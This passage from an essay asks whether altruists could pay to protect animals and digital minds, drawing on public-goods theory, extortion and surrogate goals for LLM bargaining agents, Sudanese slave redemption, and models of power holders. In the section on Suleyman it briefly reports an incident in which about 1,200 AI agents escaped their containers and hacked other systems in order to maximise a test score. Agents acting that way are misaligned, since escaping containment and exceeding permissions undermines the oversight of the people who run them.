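The contract is more likely to succeed when the gains are larger. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1 percent of their private good, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the chance of success falls to 0.001 percent, even though each person would still get $900 worth of value for $1.

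Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, proved more generally that no scheme that charges people according to how much they value the good can always give everyone a reason to join. In one of their examples, a woman with 10 units of money joins such a scheme, pays 5, and enjoys 11 units of the public good. If she stays out, she keeps all 10 and still enjoys the 6 units that the other person funds, which she prefers. The cases in which everyone would join become rarer as the group grows, and eventually disappear. Forethought notes that the proof covers only some schemes with a single round, and says it has spent less time on schemes in which people can see who has already paid.

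Forethought thinks two popular refinements don't remove the difficulty. An organiser could pay signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people still free-ride in the hope that it will succeed without them. Or a sponsor could match donations, but then somebody has to provide the matching money. Advanced technology might also create a new way to free-ride. Someone who expected an organiser to ask for his share could alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about the good, and the organiser would then leave him out. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organiser could commit to asking everyone who had ever cared, but people could try to alter themselves before she committed.

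For these reasons Forethought prefers taxation. A government can make everybody pay, so nobody gains by staying out. But it can also make people pay for things they don't value, and a minority's taxes may fund the majority's causes while its own go unfunded. Altruists who care about digital minds would therefore need most voters to agree with them at least weakly. A tax might also reduce what altruists already give. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that donors cut their gifts by exactly a dollar for each dollar the government transfers to the same cause. If a thousand donors each give $100 for animal welfare, a tax of $30 on each of them leads them to give $70, and the animals get nothing extra until the tax exceeds $100. This matters less for the people the proposal relies on, whose concern is too weak for them to give voluntarily.

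A harder problem is that nobody can tax independent power holders in a multipolar world. Forethought accepts this, and argues for spreading power widely among people while keeping one government, or a few, able to collect taxes. If there were several governments, they would still have to agree with one another. Christiano gives the example of rich countries whose citizens care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Acting separately, each country might send 10 percent of its redistribution abroad, even though all their citizens would prefer a joint commitment to send 50 percent. A treaty could fix this, but any country can refuse to sign it.

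Forethought also describes evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way to get contributions without a government or a contract. The universe may contain huge numbers of agents who reason much as we do but are too far away for us to affect. Under evidential decision theory, people should treat their own choices as evidence about what such agents choose. If a woman gives a dollar to a shared good, she then has reason to think that many of these agents are giving too, and that they would be keeping their money if she kept hers. This gives people less reason to free-ride, and gives even a single ruler a reason to contribute. If the agents include aliens with very different bodies and histories, they are less likely to favour human-like minds. But this applies only to people who accept the theory and think their choices are linked to enough distant agents, and Forethought's writers disagree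 about how large the effect would be.

### Where the result fails

The large gains in Forethought's examples come from people with linear preferences, who put a fixed weight on shared spending. Christiano doubts that most people's altruism works this way. If it did, someone who cared about himself more than 10 million times as much as about a stranger should think it absurd to donate to almost anything. Anyone who cared about himself less than that should, in a world of billions, gladly give up his whole future to make everyone else's life a little better. Most people do neither and instead give modest sums, much as they might chip in for a local park.

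That behaviour looks more like a fixed budget. Forethought points out that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar very rarely give a larger share of their income. Suppose a million people each set aside 2 percent of a $50,000 income for good causes. If they agreed to give together, then for every dollar one person gave, each of the other 999,999 would also give a dollar. But they would still give only $1,000 each, so the agreement would raise no extra money for unrepresented beings.

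The result can also change if each extra dollar people spend on themselves satisfies them less than the last. Suppose there is $1 million in total, and each person's satisfaction is the square root of the dollars they spend on themselves plus 0.01 for every dollar anyone spends on the shared good. A single ruler would keep $2,500 and give $997,500. If 100 people have $10,000 each and act separately, each keeps $2,500 and the shared good gets $750,000. If they act together, each keeps 25 cents and the shared good gets $999,975. In this example, spreading wealth more widely increases funding for the shared good only if people can coordinate.

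A single ruler can give more than even a well-coordinated group if people reach a point where they want nothing more for themselves. Suppose each person values every dollar he spends on himself at 1 until he has spent $9,000, and at nothing after that. He values each dollar of shared spending at 0.001. A ruler with $1 million spends $9,000 on himself and gives away $991,000. If the same money is split equally among 100 people, each has $10,000. When they all agree to give a dollar, the resulting $100 of shared spending is worth only 0.1 to each of them, less than the dollar he could spend on himself. So each spends $9,000 on himself first and gives the remaining $1,000, for a total of $100,000. They would give the same amount if each acted alone.

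## The case that paying for protection invites threats and more harm

Whether a few committed altruists pay for protection or a large group shares the cost, other people will learn that somebody is willing to pay to prevent suffering. Critics of payment think this is dangerous because anyone who can cause suffering cheaply can then make money by threatening or causing harm. Unrepresented beings might end up worse off than if nobody had offered to pay.

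### How an offer to pay can cause harm

The most obvious danger is an explicit threat. Suppose a man owns a data centre that he uses for weather forecasting. He learns that an altruist would pay $1 million to stop a thousand suffering digital minds from being created, and he threatens to create them unless she pays him $500,000. He has no use for the minds and would never have thought of making them if she hadn't cared.

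Paying for protection can also increase harm when nobody makes a threat. Suppose a farmer keeps 1,000 caged hens and would lose $2 a year on each additional one, so he stops there. An altruist then offers farmers $5 for every caged hen they hand over to a sanctuary. The farmer buys another 500 hens, cages them for a year at a loss of $1,000, and collects $2,500 when he gives them up. The altruist thinks she has rescued 500 hens that were in fact caged only because of her offer.

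A higher price can also bring new suppliers into a trade. One simple moral purchase Forethought mentions is buying a caged bird to free it. Suppose a market sells 100 wild birds a week at $10 each. Altruists start buying birds to free them, and the price rises to $12. Trappers, some of them new to the work, now catch 130 birds a week. Pet owners buy 90 and the altruists free the other 40. Ten fewer birds a week spend their lives in cages, but 30 more are trapped and sold. The altruists caused this by making trapping more profitable, even though nobody threatened or cheated them.

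### What threats could cost

Writing for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could undermine the gains they hope for from trade. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

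Suppose Alice threatens to mistreat the animals unless Bob pays her 10. Mistreating them would cost her 1 and bring her nothing, while Bob would consider it as bad as losing 30. If she thinks he will pay with probability *p*, and she always carries out her threat when he refuses, her average gain is 10*p* − (1 − *p*). This is positive whenever *p* is above 1/11, so the threat is worth making even if Bob gives in only one time in ten.

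Once Bob has refused, Alice has no further reason to mistreat the animals, so he might expect her to back down. To make her threat credible, she has to commit to it in advance. The reliable contracts that altruists would need to buy protection might help her do this, because a system that can enforce any promise can also enforce her promise to harm the animals.

If Bob refuses and Alice does what she said she would, that is an *executed threat*. Forethought points out that threats could ruin altruists even if nobody executed one. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

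How much damage executed threats would do depends on how good and bad things add up. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the future would be mostly great, meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have had, if executed threats used a small but meaningful share of all resources. Their answers vary with the moral view:

| How the moral view adds up value | Would the future be mostly great? |
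|---|---|
| Total value has an upper limit, goods and bads offset each other first, and bads don't weigh heavily | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Goods have an upper limit, and bads count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

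Suppose the future contains 1,000,000 units of good and 10,000 units of bad from executed threats. If the bad is subtracted from the good and the total is then capped at 100, the future still scores 100, because 990,000 units remain. If goods and bads are capped separately at 100 each, the score is 100 minus 100, or zero. If only the goods are capped, the score is 100 minus 10,000, which is far worse than an empty universe.

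Executed threats can also cancel the gains from trade on views with no limits. Suppose that without bargaining the future would contain 500,000 units of good and no executed threats, and that bargaining brings the figures above, with 500,000 more units of good and 10,000 units of bad from executed threats. For someone who thinks a unit of bad matters 50 times as much as a unit of good, the bad cancels the extra good, so bargaining has achieved nothing. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it cancels all the good. People who give priority to preventing suffering accept ratios like these. Forethought adds that the ratio could be high for a practical reason, if some terrible things take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for them.

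Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how common executed threats would be, and say they haven't studied the subject closely. They think little has been published on it partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. But because so many moral views are sensitive to executed threats, they conclude that people should try hard to prevent them, even if this requires considerable sacrifice.

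### Refusing to pay, and banning threats

Bob could adopt a policy of never giving in. If Alice is sure that he will refuse, she can only lose 1 by threatening him, so she has no reason to do it. Governments use similar reasoning when they refuse to pay kidnappers.

The policy protects the animals only if Alice believes it. If she thinks Bob is bluffing, or hasn't heard about his policy, she may make the threat, and if she has bound herself to carry it out, the animals suffer. Bob may also struggle to stick to the policy when he could stop the harm by paying 10. If a hundred altruists care about the same animals, Alice needs to find only one who will pay.

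Tobias Baumann describes a further danger in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme future suffering. People who make a living from threats lose money when their targets commit to refusing, so they have a reason to punish anyone who makes that commitment. They would punish Bob by harming what he cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive and thinks firm commitments to refuse might still be valuable.

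Bob also has to tell threats from ordinary offers. A farmer who says "I'll keep my hens in cages unless you pay me" might be making either. If he uses cages because they are cheaper, he is offering to accept a cost in return for payment, which is the kind of deal an altruist wants. If he would keep no hens without the prospect of payment, he is extorting Bob. Which one it is depends on what the farmer would do if nobody cared about hens, and he has a reason to lie about that. Baumann thinks distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult, even for an AI system built to do it.

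A legal ban would have to draw the same line. Within a country, the police can enforce laws against extortion because the state is stronger than the people who break them. Independent power holders would first have to agree on a ban, and those who are good at making threats would lose from one. They might refuse to sign, or demand payment for signing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone, so they think the danger remains even in a world with laws.

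### Giving threateners a harmless target

Baumann proposes accepting that some threats will happen and making them harmless. Suppose Alice (now the victim) cares most about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she gives him money. She could change her goals so that she also strongly wants there to be no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the change works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. Baumann calls the added aim a *surrogate goal*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016 and Baumann named it in a post the following year.

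Humans can't easily change what they care about, but they could give surrogate goals to AI systems that act for them. An altruist might tell the AI agent that manages her money to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would a threat to spend $100 on hurting animals. Someone who wants her money could then threaten to burn $100 of his own. This would be as likely to work as threatening to hurt animals, and no animal would suffer if the agent refused.

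Surrogate goals are difficult to design. Baumann argues that the goal must not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is making a threat, which is why he chose an object that hardly ever exists. It must be unrelated to the original goal, or a single act could threaten both. The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about it. It should also make threats neither more nor less attractive, because threateners might punish a change that made threats less profitable and would make more threats if they became more profitable. Even a well-chosen goal could stop working, since the difficulty of making platinum spheres might change from year to year.

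Surrogate goals are harder to use when many altruists care about the same beings. If each altruist adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals pressures only one person, while a threat against the animals still pressures all of them, so a threatener might go back to threatening the animals. Altruists would have to coordinate their surrogate goals, and Baumann doesn't know how they could. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

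Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether an agent built on a language model can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as paying for adverts that attack the user's business, and an equally costly threat to burn money. The agent had to give in to both equally often. A written instruction to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than two other methods. One was further training on examples. The other divided the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation with the model:

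1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten threat, without having seen the original.

The separation matters because a model might be less likely to give in if it has information that the threat is harmless. Further training and the three-step method matched the agent's responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. The written instruction and further training both sometimes made the model behave worse in other situations.

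The experiment tested the agent's behavior, but not whether threateners would switch to the harmless target. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a threatener who expects the same response to both threats has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. That would give threateners a reason to switch, but it would also change how the agent responds to threateners who haven't noticed the surrogate goal.

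Even a perfect surrogate goal would leave altruists paying extortionists. It also would not prevent the harm from the farmer who buys extra hens or the trappers who catch extra birds, because that harm happens before anyone refuses to pay. A holder who wants the harm for its own sake has no reason to accept a substitute.

### Buying people out of slavery in Sudan

The closest real test of whether payment draws in more harm took place in Sudan. During a civil war that began in 1983, the government in Khartoum armed militias from the Baggara, Arab cattle-herding tribes. The militias raided Dinka villages in the south, killed many of the men, and took women and children as slaves. From 1995, Christian Solidarity International (CSI), a charity based in Switzerland, paid Arab traders to bring captives home, a practice called slave redemption.

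In *My Career Redeeming Slaves*, John Eibner (1999) describes CSI's work, which he led. In April 1999, four networks of traders brought back 1,783 people, almost all of them women and children. CSI paid 50,000 Sudanese pounds for each person, which was then about $50, or the price of two goats. Eibner says the traders usually found captives by visiting farms and cattle camps and posing as slave owners who wanted more slaves. By its own count, CSI had freed 15,447 people by October 1999 and more than 64,000 by early 2002.

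UNICEF called buying slaves' freedom "absolutely intolerable". The journalist Richard Miniter argued that redeemers were enriching raiders, owners and traders, and giving raiders a strong reason to continue. The Wilson Quarterly's *Africa's New Slave Trade* reports both his argument and a reply from Michael Horowitz, an antislavery activist, who said that redemption might not solve the problem but did answer many mothers' prayers.

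Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analysed the dispute with supply and demand in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption*. Suppose raiders capture 1,000 people a year and sell them to slaveholders for $30 each. Redeemers then start buying 400 people a year, and the price rises to $40. Slaveholders now buy only 850, but raiders capture 1,250 to meet demand. Each year, the programme frees 400 people and 150 fewer end up in lasting slavery, but 250 more are captured.

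The fraction of redeemed people who are new captures depends on how strongly raiders and slaveholders respond to the price. In this example captures rise by 25 percent and slaveholders' purchases fall by 15 percent, so the fraction is 25/40. More generally, if captures rise by *s* percent and slaveholders' purchases fall by *d* percent, it is *s*/(*s* + *d*), as long as both started at the same level. If raiders can't capture more people at any price, *s* is zero, and each person redeemed means one fewer in slavery. If they can capture any number of people at the old price, the price doesn't rise, slaveholders buy as many people as before, and raiders capture one more person for each one redeemed. In this model redemption never increases the number of people who remain in slavery, but it can easily increase the number who experience it.

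Carol Ann Rogers and Kenneth Swinnerton's *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (2004) accounts for the time raiders spend looking for a buyer. In their model, redeemers can encourage raids without raising the price, by helping raiders sell sooner. Suppose a captive sells for $50, and a raider values money 1 percent less for each month he has to wait for it. If he expects to wait a year, the sale is worth about $44 to him when he decides whether to raid. If redeemers cut the wait to six months, it is worth about $47, so some additional raids become worthwhile. The model still predicts that redeemers free more people than the extra raids capture.

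Rogers and Swinnerton show that a steady price doesn't prove redemption is harmless, although its defenders often pointed out that the price in Sudan had stayed at around $50. A steady price may also mean that redeemers aren't reaching people who are already working for slaveholders. If a captive's labour is worth $100 to her holder, he won't sell her for $50, but a raider who wants a quick sale will. An offer slightly above $100 would bring slaveholders into the market as sellers. Raiders would then have to compete with them, and might even capture fewer people than before the programme began. Altruists who pay as little as possible to avoid encouraging a trade could therefore make things worse.

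Whether less slavery justifies more raids depends on what happens in a raid. In Sudan, raiders burned villages, stole cattle, and beat and raped captives on the way north. Rogers and Swinnerton thought much of the physical harm might come at this stage, so they advised redeemers there to be extremely cautious. They were less worried about cases where traffickers trick people into leaving home and the worst treatment begins only after the sale. Similarly, if an owner creates a digital mind in order to sell its release, the harm depends on what he does to it before the altruist pays.

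Nobody knows whether redemption caused more raids in Sudan. CSI said raids had declined since 1998 while its purchases grew. But Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) notes that in 1999 the southern rebels began giving automatic weapons to young Dinka men who guarded cattle, which made raiding more dangerous. There were also almost no records of how many people the raiders had taken. Some families complained that foreigners had pushed up the price of buying back their relatives, although families and chiefs generally welcomed the help.

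Many of the people CSI paid for may also never have been slaves. *The great slave scam*, a 2002 *Irish Times* investigation by Declan Walsh, reported that rebel officials had gathered local villagers, coached children in stories of abduction, and recruited soldiers or passing traders to pose as slave dealers. An Italian priest who spoke Dinka came across one redemption and recognised some of his parishioners among the supposed slaves. He heard the interpreter ask them whether they had suffered in the war, and then tell Eibner that Arabs had abducted them. At another group's redemption, a nurse saw two children she knew, still wearing bracelets from her agency's feeding centre. Even the rebels' spokesman admitted that there was a racket. CSI denied that anyone had deceived it.

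Fraud makes the figures hard to interpret. Walsh reports that the price fell from $50 to $33 while CSI bought more than 50,000 people in about two years. Growing demand should have raised the price of real captives, but fake ones cost almost nothing to supply. The exchange rate may also have affected the dollar price. If most of the captives were fake, the payments caused fewer raids than critics feared, but they freed far fewer people than donors thought and gave money to one side in a war. The fraud doesn't show that slavery in Sudan was invented. Jemera Rone of Human Rights Watch told the *Washington Post*, in a remark repeated by Christianity Today, that it "wouldn't be possible if there weren't slavery."

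Human Rights Watch neither supported nor condemned redemption in its 1999 *Background Paper on Slavery and Slavery Redemption in the Sudan*, but by 2002 it opposed purchases organised or funded by foreigners. One of its concerns was that money for captives might undermine local agreements in which the Baggara stopped raiding in return for access to Dinka pastures. But Eibner says the trading networks grew out of those agreements, which included a promise to help return captives.

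An altruist who bought protection for digital minds would face an even greater risk of fraud. A priest who knew the villagers could recognise them, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a program that displays distress is suffering. An owner could run a million copies of a program that displays pleas for help and charge altruists to switch them off.

### Paying only against a past baseline

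An altruist could refuse to pay for any harm that began after a fixed date. If she announces her offer to farmers in June but pays only for hens that were in cages in January, a farmer with 1,000 hens gets no extra money from her by buying another 500. In Sudan, researchers began compiling a register of abducted people that listed each person's name and the date and place of the raid. Human Rights Watch hoped it would show whether the people redeemers freed had really been captives. Redeemers could also have used such a list to refuse payment for anyone taken after a certain date, which would have removed the reward for new raids.

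A baseline date works best when good records exist and the altruist makes a single, unexpected purchase. If people expect her to return in five years with a new offer and a later date, they have a reason to add hens in the meantime. She also has to refuse to pay to end harm that began after the date. The 500 extra hens suffer as much as the first 1,000, and if she can't bear to leave them in their cages, the farmer gains by having bought them. A baseline is therefore a promise to refuse some sellers, and it can fail in the same ways as a promise to refuse threats.

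Fixed dates would be especially awkward for digital minds, because nearly all the minds that altruists hope to protect don't exist yet, and a rule that covered only existing minds would leave them out. An altruist could instead pay according to what a typical owner would do if nobody offered money. If owners normally run 100 workers in a data centre of a certain size, she would pay for decent treatment of 100 workers, however many a particular owner had. One owner could then do little to change the payment by behaving worse. But the altruist would need a good estimate of how owners would behave without payment, and once most of them expected to be paid, there might be no unaffected owners left to compare them with.

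Rogers and Swinnerton also suggested paying the Baggara not to raid. Such payments wouldn't create demand for captives, and the raiders would lose money each time they attacked. But the amount would have to depend on how many raids to expect without the payments, so a group that raided more beforehand could ask for more. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that someone who pays a potential extortionist a fixed sum to leave her alone similarly has to guess what he would have done without the money. They count avoiding this guess as an advantage of surrogate goals.

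### Paying an owner for what he had no right to own

Some critics would object to paying a slaveholder to free someone even if it never caused extra harm, because the payer seems to accept that he had something to sell. A commission funded by the American government concluded that people who hold abducted or enslaved people should not be paid to release them. The Middle East Forum's *Chattel Slavery in Sudan* reports this finding but defends redemption. In an account carried by ReliefWeb, CSI's president and staff replied by asking what people would do if raiders had taken their own child, wife or sister.

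American abolitionists had the same argument over Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became one of the best-known speakers against it. After he named the people who had enslaved him in his 1845 autobiography, he risked recapture and left for Ireland and Britain. In 1846, supporters led by Anna and Ellen Richardson of Newcastle raised £150, a little over $700, and bought his freedom from Hugh Auld, his legal owner.

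The purchase dismayed some of Douglass's allies. Henry C. Wright, an American abolitionist, wrote to him in December 1846 and urged him to refuse the papers. Wright believed that the purchase recognised a right to own human beings, and that Douglass would be a more powerful witness against the United States while its laws still treated him as property. Douglass replied that if he went home without the papers, his owner would have the power of the American government behind him. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he compared the payment to a ransom, or to money taken by a robber. Handing money to a robber doesn't mean agreeing that he deserves it, and Douglass thought his liberty was worth more than £150. William Lloyd Garrison, editor of the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, opposed compensation for slaveholders but defended this purchase as a ransom.

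Douglass's answer deals well with what a payment means to the person who makes it, but other people may understand it differently, especially if such payments become routine. An altruist who pays farmers to remove cages may regard the money as a ransom, while the farmers regard it as proof of their right to keep hens in cages. If a government later bans cages, the farmers could cite years of payments to support a demand for compensation, like that paid to British slave owners when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. The altruist could reduce this risk by stating in each contract that the payment covers the cost of new housing and recognises no right to use cages, and by campaigning for a ban at the same time.

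In Douglass's case, the purchase helped the campaign. He returned to the United States in 1847, started an antislavery newspaper, and went on speaking without fear that his owner would reclaim him. Hens and some digital minds could not campaign, so the people who paid for their protection would have to keep up the campaign themselves.

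## Whether power holders are indifferent, competing or hostile

The argument that a small altruistic minority can buy protection depends on most power holders being indifferent. Nobody can survey the power holders of the distant future, who may be far richer than anyone alive today and may not be human. Evidence about people today suggests that complete indifference is less common than the argument requires. Many people care a little about animals or AI systems, and some oppose protection for reasons unrelated to what it costs them.

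### What people say and how they vote

In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved minimum space rules for the hens, pigs and calves whose eggs and meat are sold in the state. In 2022, about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years. Both results make sense if most people care about animals a little, enough to accept more expensive eggs but not a large change in how farms work.

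People's purchases suggest less concern for animals than their votes do. Forethought notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and by 2025 was killing more than 70 billion land animals. Someone who votes for bigger cages may still buy the cheapest eggs, perhaps because a single shopper changes so little.

Concern for AI systems is newer and harder to measure. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022) questioned a representative sample of 1,232 Americans in late 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) added two rounds from 2023, bringing the total to 3,500 responses. In 2023, one in five adults thought that some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pain or pleasure, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Respondents gave up nothing by supporting these rights, so the figures are a poor guide to what people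 would sacrifice for sentient AI.

The Sentience Institute found in its surveys that between 2021 and 2023 Americans became more concerned about how people treat AI, but also felt more threatened by it and more often supported bans on technology related to AI sentience. Whether people support such a ban because they pity sentient AIs or because they fear them, they would be allies of an altruist who wants to prevent the creation of suffering minds, and opponents of one who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy ones.

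The answers also depend on the question and who is asked. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) cites a University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans in which 67 percent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. That is over three times the share who thought some AI was sentient in the AIMS survey, but attributing "some degree" of consciousness is a weaker claim. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the 2024 AIMS sample with people recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The two groups' attitudes differed substantially, although the Prolific group closely matched the census on age and sex.

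Surveys of the general public provide little evidence about sadism among the powerful. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 essay about who should control artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that such sadism is rare because powerful people usually care for their pets and children and put most of their energy into beating rivals. The essay still gives a 1 to 10 percent chance that whoever is most likely to gain control of ASI would be truly horrible. This estimate is one writer's guess, based on little evidence either way.

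The desire for retribution is much more common than sadism. About half of American adults favour the death penalty for murder, although wanting someone executed is different from wanting him to suffer. Hardly anyone thinks farm animals deserve punishment, so retribution matters mainly for digital minds, especially copies of people someone hates. A jailer could keep such a copy alive and in pain for thousands of years.

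Even a small hostile minority would be a serious problem. Suppose 10,000 power holders each run a million digital minds, and one holder in a thousand is hostile. If altruists bought decent treatment from all the others, they would protect 99.9 percent of the minds, but 10 million would remain with owners who refuse to sell protection. Those owners could also make more copies, so the number of victims could grow even if the number of hostile owners didn't.

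### Opposition on principle

People can refuse to protect AI systems without wishing them harm. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for "no discernible purpose". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a backlash in which people argued about users' control and whether anyone should treat software like a person.

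The ban shows that at least one important company gives its models' welfare some weight, but it is about the cheapest protection a company could offer. Anthropic loses a few users whose behaviour served no purpose, and it doesn't have to change Claude's everyday work, where most of the cost of humane treatment would arise. A user who is cruel to a chatbot also may not be hostile in the sense that matters here, since he may be sure that the chatbot can't be hurt and might stop at once if he changed his mind.

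Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, opposes this kind of protection altogether. When a podcast host asked whether Microsoft would ever do something similar, he replied, "No. Not while I'm around," TechSpot reports. One of his two main reasons in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) is that AI systems aren't conscious. He thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. He also dismisses what Claude says about its own moral status, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls the question uncertain, and that training would produce the uncertainty Claude expresses.

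His other reason is that an AI that had learned to think of itself as conscious and entitled to rights might be impossible to control. He cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise their score on a test, broke out of their containers and hacked other systems. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed their makers were unjustly imprisoning them.

If Suleyman's only objection to protecting models were that AI systems feel nothing, he would be an ordinary indifferent power holder. He could take an altruist's money and regard the protection as a harmless eccentricity. His worry about control makes him much harder to buy protection from, because he thinks protecting models endangers humanity, and covering Microsoft's costs would not address that danger. Evidence that models can suffer might not persuade him either, since he wants AI to remain without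 feelings. An altruist might still be able to pay for a less distressing training method, as long as nobody taught the model that it had a welfare to protect.

Pope Leo XIV objects for a different reason. In an address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026, he said that machines are "tools, not persons". Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes his warning that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaves people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". The danger he describes is that a company could blame its machine for what the company did. A law that punished owners for mistreating digital minds would not create this danger, because it would keep a human responsible. The Pope's argument therefore rules out rights and personhood for AI but leaves other protections open, whereas Suleyman's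 counts against almost any measure that treats a model's welfare as real.

People who value wild nature as it is could oppose protecting animals on principle. Most wild animals produce far more young than can survive, and many of the young starve or are eaten soon after birth. An altruist might want to vaccinate wild animals, rid them of parasites or limit births so that fewer die young. People who value wilderness because nobody manages it would see each of these as damage, however well it worked. They may be fond of animals and give money to save their habitats, but they would object to the Ecologists in MacAskill's story, who restore the Earth and then abolish most disease and hunger among its animals. Offering to pay for the vaccines wouldn't change their minds, because they object to the intervention itself.

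Such people could enormously increase animal suffering if they want to spread wild ecosystems to other planets, but no animal will suffer on those planets if they want them left bare.

### Altruists, rivals and easygoers

In April 2026, Forethought published a model of how competing power holders limit what altruists can achieve. In its auction of space, easygoers compete only for places near home. The rest sells cheaply to altruists, who want to fill it with many kinds of flourishing beings, and to rivals, who want something incompatible, such as copies of themselves, human-like minds, or space left untouched.

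If there are *B* altruists and *R* rivals, equally rich on average, the altruists get a fraction *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the distant resources. The model treats this fraction as the value of the whole future. With three altruists and one rival, the future would achieve three quarters of the possible value, however many easygoers there were.

Suppose a fraction *p* of people are altruists and a fraction *q* are rivals. With enough power holders, the altruists can expect a share of *p*/(*p* + *q*). A small group of power holders may include no altruist, and probably no rival either, in which case nobody does anything valuable with distant space. The expected share is therefore *p*/(*p* + *q*) multiplied by the chance that at least one holder is an altruist or a rival.

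In Forethought's example, 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, so the share levels off at one half. The model can also include destroyers, any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero. The last column below assumes that 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer.

| Number of power holders | Chance of at least one altruist | Altruists' expected share | Expected value with destroyers |
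|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% | almost 0% |

Adding people helps until an altruist is almost certain to be among them and then makes no difference, unless there are destroyers, in which case adding people eventually does harm. Forethought's examples of destroyers include someone who wants to expand through space as fast as possible and wastes most of its resources, and someone who sets off a physical process that wrecks the universe. Forethought thinks a single person probably couldn't do this much damage, because others would foresee the danger and insist on safeguards.

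The results depend heavily on how common altruists are, and Forethought's estimate ranges from 1 in a million people to 1 in 4. The estimate is the product of three guesses: that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of these people would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those who did would start from the right moral intuitions.

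From this and similar models, Forethought concludes that the best number of power holders is about 10,000 to a million. Destroyers move the best number towards the bottom of that range. If between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, which Forethought calls a wild guess, adding power holders stops helping at around 10,000. Forethought suspects that the best number is really above a million, because the models leave out other reasons to spread power, such as fairness and the kind of person who tends to win a coup.

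These figures assume that power holders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A hundred officials from one government, or a hundred employees of one AI company, would probably have much more in common. They might be no more varied than ten strangers, which would make them less likely to include an altruist than the table suggests.

The model also assumes that rivals are rare. If 1 person in 100 were a rival and 1 in 10,000 an altruist, the altruists' expected share would level off at about 1 percent once there were a few hundred power holders. When more than a tenth of power holders are rivals, Forethought thinks a few dedicated altruists add little, and it hopes for shared funding instead.

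For anyone trying to protect unrepresented beings, the most serious problem is that the model leaves out how rivals and easygoers treat the beings in their power. If one altruist and one rival divide distant space equally, the future scores one half whether the rival leaves his part empty or fills it with miserable workers. The easygoers' galaxies count for almost nothing, although farmed animals and the first large populations of digital minds would probably live there. Because the lowest possible score is zero, a hostile holder who devotes a galaxy to torture does no more damage in the model than an easygoer who ignores the galaxy.

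However, the model's altruists must have sound moral views and be willing to spend most of what they have. Buying protection requires much less. The farmer who pays her neighbours to improve their henhouses needs only to care about hens and have some money. She could be wrong about nearly everything else in ethics, so the number of people like her is probably much higher than the model's estimates.

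### How wealth can turn indifferent holders into competitors

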